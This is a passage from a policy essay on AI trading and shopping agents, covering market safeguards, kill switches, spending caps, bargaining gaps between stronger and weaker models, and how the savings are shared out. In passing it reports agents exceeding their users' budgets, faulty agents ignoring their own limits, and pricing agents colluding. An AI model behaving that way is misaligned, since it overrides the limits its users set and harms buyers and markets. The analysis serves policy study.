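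Overall trading figures are weak evidence of the rules' effects. Average daily trading in American stocks fell from about 8.5 billion shares in 2010 to just over 6 billion in 2013, then rose to almost 11 billion in 2020. Calmer markets and the later boom in small investors' trading explain those changes at least as well as regulation does. Trading costs fell a lot as markets became automated, but much of that decline came before 2010.

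Better evidence exists on the cost of slowing software down. In April 2012 Canada's regulator began charging trading firms according to how many orders, changes and cancellations they sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that this traffic fell by 30% and that the gap between buying and selling prices, which investors pay when they want to trade at once, widened by 9%. However, a charge on every message affects normal trading all day, while a check for implausible orders should rarely affect it.

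Nobody has measured how much the safeguards alone reduced failures. Regulators introduced several within a few years, usually for a whole market at once, so there is no good comparison group. Knight's loss also gave other firms a reason to improve their systems without being told to. Crashes are rare enough that a market averaging one every five years still has a 14% chance of going ten years without one. The case for these controls therefore rests mainly on past failures in which investigators could identify the check that would have stopped the orders.

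### When AI trading agents act alike

A limit on one firm's orders can't prevent a crash in which many firms sell modest amounts at the same time. AI agents could make such a crash more likely if firms build them on the same few models.

Suppose 100 traders each have a 10% chance of selling after bad news. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and the chance that 30 or more do is below one in ten million. If they all use one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell. Real agents would fall between these cases because their instructions and holdings differ.

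In laboratory versions of classic herding experiments, language models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people did. This could prevent some bubbles, but it doesn't help when agents have the same information and the same model, because they can then act alike without copying one another.

The Bank of England's concern has grown quickly. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). That month the whole committee examined the danger of agents at different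 institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

These warnings are about what could happen. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, noted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank on *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements. The project puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to find out what makes them act alike.

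Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models, and that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September. Such a switch could backfire. In 2010 shares fell to a cent partly because so many market makers' systems stopped together. If AI agents became the main buyers in a market, switching them all off while everyone else kept trading could have the same effect. Pausing the whole market and then reopening it in an orderly way would be safer.

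Small investors already have access to trading agents. In a June 2026 letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives noted that some brokers let customers connect outside AI agents but disclaim any role in supervising or auditing them. The members asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. The market access rule already requires brokers to apply some limits, but these protect the broker and the market, and don't stop an agent from putting a customer's savings into one unsuitable stock.

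Senator Warner promised a bill on financial AI when he presented his July 2026 package (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). He introduced it with John Kennedy, a Republican, on 6 August (U.S. Congress, *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, 2026). According to PRIA's summary, *FAIRR Act*, the bill would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on testing, monitoring, human oversight and limits for AI that brokers and other market firms use. Regulators would also run crisis exercises with private firms, which might have revealed that Knight had no plan for disconnecting its router. But the bill is about finance, so it wouldn't limit what Muse can buy.

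### Which controls could work outside exchanges

An exchange sees every order in its market and can stop them all. Its members need a licence, which they can lose. The products traded on it are standard, so software can flag one cent as the wrong price for a share that cost $40 a minute ago. Most online commerce has none of these advantages. Even within finance, circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets, as Adrian (2026), a senior International Monetary Fund official, warns in the speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*.

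Large online marketplaces are closer to exchanges. In December 2014 a fault in RepricerExpress, software that sets prices for small sellers, cut the price of many products on Amazon's British site to 1p for about an hour. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but some goods had already been sent. With a price band, Amazon could have held any listing whose price dropped by more than 90% in an hour until the seller confirmed it. A shop that sells through its own website has no marketplace to run this check, so the supplier of its pricing software would have to do it.

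Spending caps are easier to apply to AI agents, because banks and digital wallets already process the payments. But a cap on each purchase would not stop a fault like Knight's, where the damage came from the number of orders. An agent limited to $200 per purchase can still spend $10,000 by repeating an order 50 times. Banks and wallets should therefore also cap the daily total and hold apparent duplicates until the user confirms them. They have to run these checks themselves, because a faulty agent may ignore its own limits.

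Even a daily spending cap for each user can fail to prevent large total losses from a fault in the agent software. If an update made Muse buy an unwanted $50 item for each of a million users, they would lose $50 million in total without anyone exceeding a $200 cap. A payment company could catch this by comparing an agent provider's total orders with the usual level. The threshold for blocking orders would have to rise as more people use agents, because a limit fixed in early September 2026 would have blocked genuine Christmas shopping by late November.

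| Control | Who would run it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a user's daily spending | The user's bank or wallet | Someone with three cards has three separate caps |
| Limit on repeated orders | Shops and payment companies | Some people really do want two of the same item |
| Pause when a provider's orders jump | Payment companies | A popular sale can set it off |
| Price band | Marketplaces | A genuine clearance sale has to wait for confirmation |
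| Switch that stops an agent | The agent provider, with banks as a backup | It can interrupt refunds as well as purchases |

A general halt makes less sense for shopping than for shares. A five-second pause was enough to bring buyers back to the E-mini, but pausing all sales of headphones would only inconvenience people who want to buy them. Transfers of savings are different because they can leave a bank short of cash. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) describes agents that could help households manage their daily finances. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and £1.5 billion of cash, and a fifth of the deposits belong to people who use the same agent. If the agent finds a better interest rate elsewhere and moves all their money in one afternoon, the bank has to find £2 billion, which is £500 million more than its cash. Agent providers could prevent this by spreading routine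 transfers over several days. If banks imposed the delay instead, customers might fear for their money and start a run.

Platforms could use these limits to shut out rivals' agents, as they could with security checks, so the limits should apply equally to a platform's own assistant. The greater danger with agent providers is that they will hesitate to stop an agent, because stopping it loses sales. A regulator could require each provider to have someone on duty who may stop the agent without asking permission, and then run unannounced drills to measure how long stopping the agent takes.

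## Spreading the gains beyond the owners of AI

Even if a country makes its agents safe and honest, most of the gains could go to a few people. A loyal agent may bargain badly, the savings it produces may never reach buyers, and the workers it replaces still lose their jobs.

### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models trade their belongings. Claude asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend and haggled with the others on the office messaging system, without any human stepping in. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

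Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time to compare models. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45, and the average price was about $20. A broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

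People with the weaker agent barely noticed the disadvantage. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. A regulator who waits for complaints would therefore probably miss this kind of disadvantage. But the participants were colleagues trading things they no longer wanted, and they might have paid more attention if the amount had been $2,000 instead of $2.

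Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested larger purchases by having nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Compared with deals in which both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more. Sellers with weaker agents received 9.5% less on average. Homes dominate these averages, and an extra 2% on a $500,000 home is $10,000.

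The weakest models also exceeded their users' budgets. One small model did so in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. A wallet that enforces a spending limit would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the agent better at bargaining.

The models in that experiment are now old, but *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found similar exploitative patterns among newer ones. Big companies already use negotiating agents, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses them for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Since weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers in the older experiment, small suppliers may be at greater risk from unequal agents than shoppers are.

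### Access, quality and numbers

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of inequality between people: whether they can get and use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. An agent's quality includes its reasoning, its reliability and the tools it can use.

A tenant looking for a flat could have any of these problems. If the agent doesn't work in the tenant's language, a cheaper subscription won't help. If the largest letting site blocks the agent, the tenant needs a rule on platform access rather than a cleverer one. If a rival applicant runs 50 agents that book every viewing within seconds, the site can limit each person to a few viewings, however many agents they have. Extra agents don't always help, because near-identical ones tend to duplicate one another's work, as Sharp and colleagues note.

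Differences in bargaining skill are harder to fix. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a proposal to restrict agents to dealing with others of similar ability. A retailer would have to use a weaker agent for customers with weaker agents, or turn those customers away. A simpler rule would require large sellers to offer every customer a posted price, which the customer could accept without haggling. That would limit how much people with weak agents can lose, though sellers might raise the posted price to leave room for discounts.

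Agents could also reduce inequality. Wealthy people already have lawyers and financial advisers, so a decent free agent would help them less than it would help everyone else. Whether inequality grows therefore depends partly on how good the free agents are, not only on how much better the best ones are.

### When everyone has an agent

A group can do worse when each member has an equally good AI agent than when they all share one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in four simulated settings where people had to share something scarce. In one, researchers needed more computing than their common overnight budget allowed. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had their own Opus 5 agent and the agents could message one another, together they achieved 30%.

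Every team ran on a single model, so differences in ability can't explain the gap. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. When groups ordered food or booked a trip together, one member's special request was almost always sent to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not received it by the time it checked out.

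Better rules for the shared system closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders and bookings that had failed with Opus 5 agents. Without any change, 46% succeeded, compared with 73% when the system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. In a simulated clinic where patients' agents competed for urgent appointments, clearer instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single shared agent achieved. Clinics and booking sites could adopt such rules without letting one company's agent decide who gets what.

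In some settings, a person may do better without an agent. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents received the same traffic warning. Of 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. In mixed groups with many agents, the agents did worse than the people. Studies of whether agents help a market should therefore report results separately for people who use agents and people who don't, because a good overall average could hide losses among the users.

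### Who keeps a £10 saving

How much buyers gain also depends on competition between sellers. Suppose it costs a shop £60 to supply a suitcase, and an agent that handles orders and returns cuts this to £50. At a price of *P* pounds, 100 − *P* people buy one, so each £1 increase in price means one fewer buyer (linear demand).

If many shops compete and all of them have the agent, the price falls from £60 to £50 and buyers save the whole £10. A monopolist with cost *c* and price *P* earns (*P* − *c*) × (100 − *P*), which is highest when the price is halfway between the cost and £100, so its price falls from £80 to £75. Buyers save £5 per suitcase, and the shop's margin rises from £20 to £25. The shop also sells 25 suitcases instead of 20, so its profit rises from £400 to £625.

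Competition between shops isn't enough to spread the gains if only one shop has the agent. That shop can charge just under its rivals' £60 and keep nearly all of the saving. If a single developer controls the agent, it can likewise take nearly all of the saving by charging each shop almost £10 per sale.

| Situation | Fall in price | Extra margin for the shop | Fee to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
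| Shops compete, and all have a free agent | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| One shop has no competitors and has a free agent | £5 | £5 | £0 |
| Shops compete, but only one has the agent | Almost £0 | Almost £10 | £0 |
| Shops compete, and one developer controls the agent | Almost £0 | Almost £0 | Almost £10 |

Most real markets fall in between. In a standard model where each shop decides how many suitcases to stock, two shops would cut the price by £6.67, and five shops would cut it by £8.33. Collusion between pricing agents would push a market with several shops towards the monopoly result.

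The monopolist passes on exactly half of a cost saving only because demand is linear. If it always lost 2% of its sales when it raised its price by 1%, it would charge double its cost, and a £10 saving would cut its price by £20. Buyers would still pay twice what the suitcase cost to supply, so a large price cut doesn't prove that competition is strong.

### What developers can charge

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton (2025) study the last case in the table on the scale of a whole economy. They model a country that buys its AI from one foreign supplier. The supplier can charge firms each time they use the AI, which raises the cost of every sale and keeps prices up. It can also charge a fixed fee for access, so fewer firms can cover their costs and customers have less choice. It typically sets these fees as high as it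 can without driving firms back to their old methods.

High fees for AI can hurt displaced workers twice, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". When firms adopt AI, the workers they no longer need crowd into other industries and push down wages there. A firm that has automated a task won't undo that over a slightly higher fee, so the fee doesn't help these workers. In many economic models it would, because firms would hire some of them back. Instead, their wages stay lower and the fee raises the prices they pay.

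Capping one fee does little good if the supplier can raise another. Suppose a developer charges shops £9 per suitcase for using its AI agent, and a regulator caps that charge at £2. The developer could respond by adding an access fee of £70,000 a year. A shop that sells 10,000 suitcases a year would pay the same as before. A shop that sells 1,000 would pay £72 per suitcase for an agent that saves it £10 on each, so it would stop using the agent. The cap would widen the gap between large and small shops.

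This is a good argument for competition policy, because rivalry between developers can hold down both fees without a regulator setting either. A government can block mergers between developers, stop exclusive deals with phone makers, and make it easier for shops to switch agents. Freely available models also limit what a developer can charge, if small firms can afford to run them.

The model probably overstates the harm to a country that has its own AI companies, because it assumes AI profits go abroad. Some of an American developer's profits return to Americans through taxes and pension funds, but Athey and Scott Morton think their assumption may be a useful approximation where profits reach few people. They also accept that limiting profits too strictly could weaken the incentive to develop better AI. In their model, even cheap AI can leave displaced workers worse off unless other industries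 can employ them productively.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find a trade-off in how an AI company with social aims should set its prices. If it cares about general welfare as well as profit, it should charge close to what the AI costs to provide. If it cares most about stable employment, it should charge more than the profit-maximising price for a while, especially when its AI may replace low-paid workers. That could give travel clerks time to retrain, but every traveller would pay higher prices in the meantime.

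### Public and subsidised agents

Governments could also provide an agent themselves or help people pay for private ones. Sharp and colleagues leave open which would work better, but warn that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition.

Poorer households may gain more from cash than from a free subscription to a better shopping agent. Suppose the agent costs $240 a year and saves its user 2% on purchases with negotiable prices, roughly the largest gap that Zhu and colleagues found for buyers. The savings exceed the price only if the user spends more than $12,000 a year on such purchases. A household that spends $3,000 would save $60, so it would be better off with the $240 in cash.

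The case is better for agents that deal with the government. Sharp and colleagues suggest that public agents could fill in forms and look for benefits people are entitled to. A $240 agent would be worth the money if it had a one-in-three chance of finding a missed benefit of $1,000. A government could achieve some of this by simplifying its forms.

### Steering AI towards work that complements people

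Competition and public agents mainly help people as buyers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) proposes that governments influence the kinds of AI that companies build, so that workers gain too. It describes two imagined tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides almost anyone through a repair, so the airline needs fewer trained mechanics. The other analyzes a trained mechanic's photographs and data and suggests what to test next. Both could make repairs cheaper, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

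Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies underinvest in the second kind of tool because automation looks more profitable and because many AI researchers see the highest goal as building machines that outdo people at everything. Their nine policy proposals include investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise.

*Steering Technological Progress*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that steering technology is worth more when a government has no efficient way to compensate people who lose out. It also argues that redistribution becomes the better policy if technology eventually takes away most of the value of human work.

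Critics doubt that governments can tell in advance which technologies will displace workers. *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, gives the example of telephone operators. Automatic switches replaced many operators, most of them women, and those who lost their jobs were less likely to be working years later. But younger women found other work, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. A government that had protected the operators' jobs might have delayed these changes.

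Gans, who also modelled how governments learn about AI's harms, objects that "pro-worker" is too vague to guide policy. A tool that lets less trained people do skilled work raises their pay but may lower the pay of people who already have the skill. Education has the same effects, and few people call it anti-worker. Gans would first want to identify the market failure.

The best reply is that some kinds of steering don't need a forecast. Suppose a travel agency spends £25,000 on a clerk's wages and £5,000 on employment taxes, while an AI agent that does the same work costs £27,000. The agency saves £3,000 by replacing the clerk, but without the tax the clerk would be £2,000 cheaper. A government could reduce that tax without predicting anything about AI, although it would have to raise the money elsewhere. The example also partly answers Gans, because it identifies a specific distortion.

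Governments have to choose AI tools for their own schools and hospitals, and they can ask teachers and nurses which ones help. A ban on agents that replace travel clerks would be much harder to defend, because it would depend on the kind of prediction that critics doubt.

### What the economists' statement calls for

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the full text and reports that the statement had almost 2,000 signatures within days.

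The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It names large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it to complement people and benefit society.

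The statement doesn't mention AI agents, registration, liability or taxes, and Poets&Quants (2026) notes that it offers no policy prescriptions, so it can't be cited in support of either protective or permissive rules for agents. Its signatories disagree about a lot. Acemoglu wants to redirect AI away from replacing people, while Furman doubts that regulators could do this. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and their employers have a direct interest in what governments do.

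John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers who followed the statement would be steering a technology before anyone understands its effects. In a Cato Institute podcast, he argued that governments usually steer new technologies by slowing them down to protect someone, and that they can respond to job losses if they occur. A month after the statement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but a 19% employment gap for young workers. Cochrane thinks other causes could explain young people's difficulties. Governments can make it easier for people who lose their jobs to get help, whatever the cause, without settling that question first.

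### What has to come from taxes

Suppose agents save travel companies £100 million a year, £75 million of it by replacing 3,000 clerks who each earned £25,000 a year. If the companies have to pass the whole saving on to 10 million travellers because of competition, each traveller gains £10 a year on average. A replaced clerk who also travels gets the same £10 but has lost a £25,000 salary.

No rule on how agents behave can make up that difference. Paying every clerk half their old wage for a year would cost £37.5 million, or £3.75 of each traveller's £10. Travellers would still keep £6.25 each, but only the tax system can transfer the money. A year's support may be too short, because the telephone operators who found new jobs often earned less. A government could add wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between someone's old pay and their new pay. If a clerk found a job at £19,000,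 covering half the gap would cost £3,000 a year. Unlike steering, wage insurance doesn't depend on predicting which technology will displace whom, because the government pays after someone has lost income.

A tax on AI profits raises the most money where competition is weak. If travel companies kept half of the £100 million saving, a 25% tax on their extra profit would raise £12.5 million, a third of the cost of supporting the clerks. If competition made them pass the whole saving on to travellers, there would be no extra profit to tax, and the money for the clerks would have to come from general taxes on income or spending. If a foreign developer took most of the saving in fees, its profits might be hard to tax.

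Public ownership stakes have a similar weakness. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund for AI. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that the US government could take 5% of OpenAI and other leading developers. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. If the stake paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $6 a year.

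A government stake in AI companies would be a kind of insurance against those companies coming to own a large share of the economy, because the stake would then be worth far more. But the government would also have a reason to tolerate high fees, since it would share in the profits. An independent fund that holds the shares without voting rights would reduce that conflict of interest, though the treasury would still gain from weak competition.

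Competition law and rules on agents can help buyers and small firms keep more of what agents save, and can limit what people lose when their agent is weak. A government that wants to protect the clerk's income has to pay for that from its budget, and can start before deciding how to regulate agents.
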